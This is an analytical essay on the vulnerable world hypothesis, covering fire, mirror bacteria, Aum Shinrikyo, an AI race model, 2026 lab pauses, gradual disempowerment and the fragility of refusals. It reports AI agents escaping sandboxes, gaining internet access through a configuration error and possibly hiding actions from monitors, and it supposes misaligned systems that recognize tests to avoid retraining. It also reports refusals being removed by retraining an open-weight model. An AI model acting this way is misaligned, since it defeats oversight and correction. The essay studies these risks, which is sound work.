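Experts have sometimes been badly wrong about what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off" and cited his own expertise in explosives. He had a scientific background too, as a former instructor in physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. But someone who knows only about ordinary explosives would find it implausible that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy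 a city.

The energy in a bomb is also cheap. According to Nielsen, a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The American B83 hydrogen bomb cost even less, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money. So the scarcity of fissile material, not the price of energy, keeps such bombs out of ordinary people's reach.

Nielsen imagines a planet to show that a civilization could be in great danger without suspecting it. The planet's atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains. A thin coating of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air contained a little oxygen, keeps the grains stable. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Eventually a chemist learns to make some oxygen and a very hot spark. The magnesium ignites and burns so fiercely that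 it breaks up the surrounding carbon dioxide and uses the oxygen to keep burning. The fire spreads from dune to dune and destroys everything it reaches.

Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the planet is not evidence about the Earth. But the example does show that the actual laws of physics permit a vulnerable world, whereas Bostrom's window-glass bomb requires different laws. It also shows why a long and peaceful history can be worthless as evidence of safety. The inhabitants might have lived safely for a million years, and only their growing knowledge put them in danger.

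Earth's history is much better evidence against disasters that need only heat or a collision than against ones that need a design. An optimist might argue that anything easy and catastrophic would already have happened by accident in the billions of years Earth has existed. People have used this argument to dismiss ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen thinks the argument is reasonable up to a point. It fails where there are so many possible arrangements of matter that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance. A chemist who understands water can go straight to the few arrangements that look promising.

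Nielsen calls a cheap, easy way to cause immense destruction a "recipe for ruin". He originally thought that the laws of physics and the level of technology determined whether such recipes existed. He changed his mind because accidents of history matter too. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that has already acquired immunity. The order of inventions also matters, since a missile is less frightening if a working missile shield came first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be ruinous whatever else people had built. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings, because something comparable has happened twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the air with oxygen.

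If most dangerous recipes are not dominant, whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true depends partly on what we do. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering is now making world-changing destruction possible for smaller groups.

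### Fire

Fire is the nearest everyday equivalent of a recipe for ruin. Anyone can buy matches, one match can burn down a building full of people, and no police force can stop every arsonist. Yet civilization has always lived with fire under the default condition.

It has done so at considerable expense. Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues (2017), in *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, put the cost for 2014 at $328.5 billion, or 1.9 per cent of US GDP. Protection accounted for $273.1 billion and losses for $55.4 billion, so Americans spent almost five dollars on preventing and fighting fires for every dollar they lost to them. Nielsen's figure of more than $300 billion a year for fire safety is right only if it includes the losses. The study covered fires in buildings but not wildfires or vehicle fires, according to the University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in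 the United States is…* (2017). The State of Connecticut's *NFPA Reports Total Cost of Fire Up 38 Percent from 1980* puts the cost in 2010 at about 2.2 per cent of GDP, a share roughly one-third lower than in 1980.

People spend this money on buildings that burn slowly and on alarms and sprinklers, and almost none of it on making matches safe. *No silver bullet*, a Roots of Progress essay on the history of fire safety, describes the result as a deliberate achievement that relied on many layers of defence. This is probably the best real example of a friendly world, because society protects itself from a destructive power that everybody holds, without watching everybody.

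The same may not hold for every technology. Even a severe fire stops when it runs out of fuel, and neighbouring cities can learn from it to build in brick. A germ that spreads between continents before anyone falls ill would leave much less time to learn. Cost could also become a problem if there were many such dangers. Protecting against ten of them, each as expensive as fire, would take nearly a fifth of GDP.

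### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the most discussed recent candidate for a black ball. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms share one handedness for proteins and one for DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary one with every such molecule reversed. According to Nielsen, some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize these bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction.

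Nobody has made mirror life, but until recently some scientists were working on its basic elements out of curiosity. In 2024 many of them joined in publishing a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

If they are right about the danger, this is important evidence for the hypothesis, because ordinary, well-meant research was heading towards something that could wreck the biosphere. Mirror bacteria would be a black ball in Bostrom's sense only if somebody could build them, they thrived outside the laboratory, and people could not contain them. The episode is also mildly encouraging about human foresight, because the researchers saw the danger in advance and stopped, whereas on the magnesium planet the first warning is the fire. But their promise binds only themselves, and it would be much less reassuring if students could one day build a mirror bacterium.

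### Would anyone do it?

A Type-1 vulnerability also requires people who would use the technology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual answer to sceptics who doubt that anybody wants to end the world. It was founded in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some of them scientists. Its leaders predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would begin the apocalypse in 1997 and that their followers would be among the few survivors. According to Nielsen, after the cult failed to win political power in 1990, the leaders set about causing the apocalypse themselves. They worked on chemical and biological weapons, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more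 than four million people.

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, a tiny fraction of the harm its leaders wanted. The case shows that one group can have the motive, money and scientific training, but that in the 1990s all three together were not enough to cause destruction on the scale the leaders wanted. The hypothesis is about whether they would be enough with better technology. The case also does little to confirm Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual is more than one person in a million. Most of the members knew nothing of the plans, and the leaders expected to be saved, so it is not clear that even the leaders would have destroyed civilization at a high cost to themselves.

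In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, published in *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that the debate has paid little attention to what makes somebody join the apocalyptic residual. He warns against imagining it as a fixed list of people, and suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual's members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when aliens make contact she invites them to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments respond to the danger with surveillance and policing, drift towards totalitarianism, and so create more people who want to destroy everything.

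A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, though Ćirković also draws on scholars who have written about the death-loving side of totalitarian movements. Repression can be at most one source among several, since Ye's main ally in the same novel is an American billionaire who reaches the same conclusion through radical environmentalism, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy.

Even if the effect is real, it might not change the answer much. In the earlier example, police who stopped nine attackers in ten cut the chance of devastation from 65 per cent to 48. If their methods also doubled the residual to 16,000 people, the chance would be 53 per cent. The policing would still reduce the risk, but by about 12 percentage points instead of 17. These figures cover only the risk of devastation, not the other harm a repressive government does.

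### Looking into the urn

Ćirković proposes a different way to judge the hypothesis, which is for researchers to map possible technologies, including ones that nobody has built yet. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random, when each technology grows out of others in ways that people can study. The map would be like a good car mechanic's mental map of a car, which leaves out many parts but shows how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. Researchers could then identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. Ćirković grants that the task is very complex, but gives several examples of experts who declared something impossible shortly before others did it.

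A map that marked a definite black ball would more or less prove that the urn contains one, but a map without any would be much weaker evidence that it contains none, because the most worrying inventions are the ones nobody has thought of. Drawing the map could also be dangerous, because a hint from a credible expert that something is possible may be most of what another expert needs. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor once told the writer John McPhee that there was a way of making a crude nuclear bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design after reading the interview. People who find strong evidence for the hypothesis may therefore have good reason to keep it to themselves, so the public evidence could be weaker than the total evidence. But believers in any hidden danger can make this argument, so it should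 not count for much.

David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis" (2020) places the danger in complexity and interdependence instead. If a country's electricity, payments and food deliveries all come to depend on one another, a failure in one could bring down the rest. Each system could be an improvement on what it replaced, so someone reviewing the inventions one by one would approve them all. Bostrom's formal definition can cover this case, since it refers to a set of capabilities and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But his urn is a misleading picture of this kind of danger, and neither stricter policing nor a ban on particular inventions would obviously fix it. Manheim's hypothesis also weakens the argument from survival, because the tightly connected world economy is recent and has had little time to fail.

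### Can anyone test it?

Critics can fairly object that the hypothesis is untestable because "at some point" sets no deadline. Nielsen agrees that it is not testable in the usual sense. Inventing a cheap technology that immediately killed everyone would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not show that this outcome had been nearly inevitable, and no one would survive to report it. The vulnerable world hypothesis also covers every technology people might ever develop, far too many to examine.

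Another difficulty is that the hypothesis sets no deadline. Any constant risk of devastation adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough. At a risk of one in a thousand a year, civilization has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding devastation for 5,000 years. If "extremely likely" means "extremely likely eventually", the hypothesis is close to trivial. To be interesting, it has to mean that devastation would follow fairly soon after people gained the capabilities, perhaps within a few decades.

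On that reading, observations can at least make the hypothesis more or less plausible. It would become less plausible if cheap defences kept appearing soon after new weapons, or if biologists found basic reasons why no germ could be both very deadly and very contagious. It would become more plausible if researchers discovered several more dangers like mirror bacteria, especially ones that needed little skill or equipment. A single discovery can often confirm a claim that something exists, while failed searches only gradually make the claim less plausible.

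### How much to believe it

Bostrom leaves the question open, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day if institutions stay as they are. He admits that this is partly intuition, and that intuitions vary with training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists have seen societies adapt to shortages and shocks, and each group may underrate what the other knows.

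The case for a Type-1 vulnerability depends on two claims. The first is that people will eventually be able to develop a technology that would let a small group kill hundreds of millions. This seems more likely than not, given how little anyone understood about nuclear energy a century ago and how quickly biology is advancing. The second is that, once they can, neither protective technology nor ordinary institutions could keep the danger below Bostrom's threshold. The evidence on this is much more evenly balanced, since fire and the ozone hole count against the claim and the nuclear near misses count for it. Somebody who gave the first claim a probability of 60 per cent, and the second 50 per cent if the first is true, would arrive at 30 per cent for Type-1 vulnerabilities and would have to add something for the other types. These figures are guesses, and a reasonable person could defend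 10 per cent or 80 per cent, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify 0.1 per cent or near certainty.

A probability in that range is high enough to affect decisions. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

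The same calculation can be applied to the vulnerable world hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, that if it is true there is a 20 per cent chance of the capabilities arriving while the default condition persists, and that devastation would kill 15 per cent of people. Each person's risk of death is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.6 per cent. At the American value of a statistical life, removing that risk entirely would be worth $60,000 per person, and removing a tenth of it would be worth $6,000 per person.

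This does not justify every precaution proposed in the hypothesis's name. A precaution has to work, and a loss of privacy or freedom is harder to weigh than the cost of a sprinkler system. But the researchers who gave up on creating mirror life were right not to wait for proof that it would be catastrophic, since the only conclusive proof might have been the catastrophe itself.

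## Superintelligence as a dangerous technology in its own right

Superintelligence fits Type-2a best, and Type-2a is also the only type for which there is much evidence of how the people concerned behave.

### A race between developers

In a note, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer does not want a disaster, but it would get most of the benefits of winning, while everyone in the world would share the risk.

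He cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

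A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams compete with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.6, a team that cuts its level to 0.59 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.6 more to it than losing, so the extra chance raises its expected utility by 0.006. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it lowers expected utility by 0.005. Because the team gains overall and the other team can make the same calculation, both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

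The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team expects a payoff of 0.25, when it could have expected 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. With five teams, each wins only one time in five and so bears less of the cost of its own recklessness. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. In general, when no team knows anyone's capability,

P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en),

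or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
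| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster considerably. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When every team's capability is known to all, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.8 runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and one that leads by 0.1 runs a 90 per cent risk. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

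Nobody can measure μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. A 50 per cent chance of disaster would also be lower than the "extremely likely" that the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. But if each new generation of AI brought another race of this kind, the chance of getting through five without disaster would be only about 3 per cent. However, the formulas leave out the customers, courts and regulators who might punish a careless team.

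### What the laboratories did in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

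Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it loosened that commitment in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

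Several companies then slowed down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

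Later that month another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

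On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable, and it will postpone pretraining again if its safeguards are still not good enough in January.

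Developers can resist the race incentive for a few weeks. In a November statement, OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

However, *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader will give up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Better evidence against the race model would be a company that fell behind because it was careful and stayed careful anyway. The training pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether any company would do that. Self-interest might also explain OpenAI's pauses, because they followed security failures and continuing could have led to more break-ins and lawsuits.

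Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the company had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even the article's author believes that something was postponed.

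Amodei (2026) thinks that competition can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits prefer a company with responsible practices and its rivals then copy them. If he is right, precautions can offset part of the disadvantage they create, and subtracting all of s from a team's score exaggerates that disadvantage. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pursues this strategy by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well.

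Safety might also require far more time than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This concern is a practical example of a high value of e. Even Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would have the United States resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

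OpenAI has started publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the hope that other laboratories will adopt it as a common yardstick. In the race model, this could make matters worse, because rivals who know how close they are take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Publishing the figures is therefore a gamble that an agreement will follow. Laboratories that want an agreement must also consider competition law, on which *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers advice.

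### A fault that everybody misses

Even if developers were not racing and could take as long as they liked, someone would still have to decide when a superintelligence was safe. The Type-0 category covers the possibility that careful, fully coordinated developers judge this wrongly.

Developers could miss an unintended goal in an AI system because they mostly judge the system by its behaviour. They reward good behaviour in training and look for bad behaviour in testing. A system with an unintended goal might behave well in both, especially if it can work out that people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off.

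Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system is misaligned. Aligned systems always pass a certain test, and misaligned ones pass it one time in ten. A pass then reduces the chance of misalignment to about 2.4 per cent. But if a misaligned system can recognize the test and always passes, the chance stays at 20 per cent, no matter how many tests with the same weakness the system passes.

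OpenAI's September pause showed how much ordinary checking can miss. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research separately found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These were faults in computer security, not in the systems' goals. But OpenAI also says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so checking gets more difficult as mistakes become more serious.

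The same events also allow a more hopeful reading. People found these faults while the systems were still too weak to devastate anything, and OpenAI says it has fixed them. AI developers can study many small failures, whereas physicists who feared a strangelet disaster could not have learned from a smaller one first. Studying small failures helps if powerful systems fail in the same ways as weak ones, but it would not reveal a system that behaved well only because it could not yet overpower anyone.

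Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to think otherwise. Thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out. A developer facing a Type-0 vulnerability could sincerely make the same promise and still keep building because it never saw a reason to stop.

Superintelligence is still a slightly imperfect example of Type-0, because the danger of misalignment is well known. If developers had serious doubts but launched anyway for fear of a rival, that would be a Type-2a case. Coordination would make a Type-0 mistake less likely by giving developers more time. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research, and no amount of time guarantees that they will notice every mistake.

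### Handing over control in small steps

People might also lose control of the world without any AI system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that many separate decisions to rely on AI could together remove human influence, even if nobody set out to seize power.

Their argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because voters and laws push them to, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems could do all this better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to care what people want, and strikes or mass protests would lose much of their force.

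Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. If wages are half of a firm's costs and AI cuts the wage bill by 80 per cent, total costs fall by 40 per cent. A competitor that keeps its staff out of loyalty will probably go bankrupt. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less need to keep workers healthy and educated. Those companies can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. People who rely on AI for news and advice may gradually come to see the arrangement as normal.

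This is very close to Type-2b, with delegation in place of emissions. But it might not count as the devastation of civilization, because world GDP could rise throughout and nobody would have to die. A permanent loss of human influence could still ruin humanity's future, so the argument supports the existential version of the vulnerable world hypothesis more directly than the ordinary one.

Some critics doubt that this could happen if AI systems really did what their owners wanted. A loyal system would warn its owner that he was losing influence and help him respond. People can also keep some power without working, as pensioners and shareholders do, and a gradual change would give voters time to react.

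The objection about loyal AI is only partly convincing, because the problem can arise even when everyone is well informed. A loyal AI adviser would have to tell the firm's owner, correctly, that keeping his staff would ruin him. It could, however, help him and his competitors negotiate a rule that bound them all. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, since they live in states that still need most citizens to work. States that depend on oil revenue are a better comparison. Their governments are often less accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

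The incentive to hand over control is plausible, but it is far from certain that institutions would act on it. OpenAI's November statement proposes limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Such limits would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because an AI system only has to be cheaper than a worker to replace him, not vastly more intelligent.

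### When superintelligence is cheap

The first superintelligence will probably be so expensive that only a few companies and governments can run one. The apocalyptic residual would struggle to get access, so a Type-1 vulnerability would come later, if at all. If using a superintelligence for a major project cost $1 billion at first and the price halved every year, it would fall to about $1,000 in 20 years. If the price fell tenfold every year, it would reach $1,000 in six years.

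Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but could not carry out its plans. Nielsen worries that superintelligence may greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". A cult would no longer have to recruit experts or even understand its own plan. He adds that anyone who can make one such artificial mind can make a million and run each a thousand times faster.

A superintelligence that reliably refused to help with mass murder would not create this vulnerability, however cheap it was. Nielsen doubts that refusals will stay reliable for long. Developers can easily adapt the techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones, and he expects armed forces and many open-source groups to want systems without the usual restrictions. A single unrestricted system in wide circulation would make the other systems' refusals irrelevant.

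But a fanatic with a $1,000 superintelligence would be in a different position from one with a window-glass bomb. By the time the price had fallen that far, governments and large companies would have been using superintelligence for years, and they could afford many more copies than he could. Cheap superintelligence is a Type-1 vulnerability only if attacking is so much easier than defending that these advantages would not protect them.

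### A technology that is also an actor

In all four of Bostrom's types, a technology does harm because people use it, whether out of malice, fear, convenience or ignorance. A superintelligence with lasting goals of its own, unlike a bomb, would be both the technology and a new actor. In a minor incident in September, OpenAI's research model found a configuration error and used it to access the internet, though no employee had decided to give it access. The incident is not evidence that the model had lasting goals of its own.

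The semi-anarchic default condition does not allow for this, because its "diverse motivations" are human ones. They would no longer describe everyone who mattered.

Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual also works differently for software, because identical copies share the same motives, while people's motives vary more or less independently. Suppose each AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy civilization. Among a million independently designed systems, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. If all million are copies of a single design, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that any of them does, but then they all do. Copying makes the world safer here because the chance of a bad design is tiny. If that chance were 20 per cent, there would be a 20 per cent chance of facing a million hostile systems at once. Police who could stop 999 lone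 attackers in every 1,000 would not be prepared for that, especially if they relied on copies of the same system for surveillance.

This also limits what leaving the default condition can achieve. A world government that monitored every citizen could stop people from building a dangerous superintelligence. If one were already running, the government could help only by restraining a machine much more intelligent than its officials.

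One could still fit superintelligence into the typology by treating it as a powerful actor under Type-2a, since Bostrom's definition does not require the actor to be human. The system would also have the incentive that Type-2a requires, because it could not achieve most goals if people switched it off. But Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is an authority above states, and a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let it dominate the world) would not need to accept one.

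Nielsen considers the power that superintelligence would give people a more basic problem than the possibility of a superintelligence going rogue. Many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible, and he thinks some of them have wrongly dismissed the danger altogether for that reason. Even if every system did exactly what its user asked, a cult with access to cheap superintelligence could be disastrous, and so could gradual disempowerment.

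Anyone who takes rogue systems seriously has to revise Bostrom's view that efforts to shrink the apocalyptic residual would achieve little. Developers shape an AI system's motives, and if they get them right once, every faithful copy will have the same ones. Alignment could therefore reduce the danger from rogue superintelligence far more than moral improvement could reduce the danger from human fanatics, at least until somebody retrained a copy.

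## Superintelligence as a source of other dangerous technologies

A superintelligence that never disobeyed anyone could still lead to the devastation of civilization by helping people invent something else. Nielsen made this argument in a talk in April 2025. It has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge lets people do great good and great harm.
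2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, and would reduce the skill and money people need to use what it discovers.
3. Developers can train one AI system to refuse dangerous requests, but this does not bind any other system, so somebody will have one that helps.
4. If nature contains recipes for ruin, people will therefore probably find them and use them, even if no AI system ever goes rogue.

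Nielsen concedes that his real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, not superintelligence itself. But he thinks a superintelligence could quickly find recipes for doing this that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. He also doubts that brain implants or genetic enhancement would make people safer, because more capable humans could find the same recipes.

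Nielsen's argument also covers people who want power over others. Many more people want this than want to end the world, as doomsday cults do, and he expects them to compete for any technology that provides it. Superintelligence could therefore create Type-2a vulnerabilities between governments as well as Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### A stricter hypothesis than Bostrom's

Nielsen's version of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is narrower than Bostrom's. He asks whether there is a technology that is cheap, easy to make and easy to use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom sets the threshold at 15 per cent and puts no limit on the technology's cost. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen acknowledged that his version is "slightly different and more extreme".

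Suppose only five governments could afford a certain weapon, but they were almost certain to use it in a war that would kill two billion people. The weapon would make Bostrom's hypothesis true, but it would be too expensive to be a recipe for ruin. A reader who finds cheap doomsday devices far-fetched therefore has a reason to reject Nielsen's hypothesis but not Bostrom's. Superintelligence could still be dangerous by helping to invent the expensive weapon.

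### How well the steps hold up

History supports the claim that understanding is dual-use. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern molecular biology, new materials, semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how physicists could have had the benefits without the weapons. In biology, Nielsen observes that someone who learns to control a process well enough to improve it can often make it worse too. He calls this a heuristic, and says that only experience can show whether deeper understanding does more good than harm in our universe. The same biological understanding also produces vaccines, so the dual-use claim alone does not show that the harms will outweigh the benefits.

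It is less clear how much superintelligence would speed up discovery. Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a technology, spending four years thinking and six growing cells, building prototypes and waiting for results. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast. To discover threats ten or a hundred times faster, as Nielsen imagines, it would also have to shorten the physical work.

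A superintelligence might be able to discover other dangerous technologies. Nielsen assumes that it can act in the physical world, which would include running experiments. It might also need fewer experiments than human scientists do. He points out that AlphaFold and similar AI programs surpassed the best human scientists at designing proteins after training on data that were already public. But a superintelligence could learn only so much from existing data, and nobody knows how much dangerous knowledge could be worked out from them.

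There is some direct evidence that refusals are fragile. In 2023 a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and made it far more helpful to somebody looking for pandemic agents. The Arc Institute, a biology research organization, took a different precaution with Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. The institute left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model is very bad at producing human viruses. But according to Nielsen, the institute warns in its paper that further training may get around this, and gene therapy companies have good commercial reasons to do that training.

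Nielsen thinks the problem is permanent. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, and developers can check their progress towards it against reality. They have no comparable test for which truths are too dangerous to reveal, so they will set different limits.

However, Esvelt's group and the Arc Institute worked with models that outsiders could modify, so their experience does not show that anyone could easily remove the refusals of a superintelligence that a company kept on its own guarded computers. Another organization could build an unrestricted one, but this would be very expensive at first, and governments might be able to watch the few organizations that could afford it. How long that would remain true depends on how fast dangerous capabilities spread.

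### Does alignment work make things worse?

Nielsen concludes from his argument that much of the work on alignment hastens the arrival of catastrophic technologies without doing anything to protect the world from them. Many AI safety researchers have resisted this conclusion.

Companies provide some kinds of safety without being forced to, because customers avoid dangerous products. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety" and thinks most alignment work belongs to it. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Such failures gave later developers a strong reason to make their systems behave. One method they used was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training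 steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race towards superintelligence.

Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people who are not customers, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the harms of superintelligence to be of this kind. AI companies will therefore spend heavily on making their systems obedient, but nobody will have a comparable reason to spend on helping the rest of the world withstand what those systems discover.

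Nielsen does not want anybody to build unaligned systems. In the postscript, he compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms are probably necessary, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will end up with big biceps and a bad stroke. He advises people to work on governance, new institutions or a slowdown, and to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up capacity elsewhere. He also believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

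Whether he is wrong depends partly on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by five percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by two years. The programme does more harm than good only if each lost year of preparation would have lowered the other risks by more than 2.5 points. Someone who expects governments to waste those two years should therefore welcome the programme.

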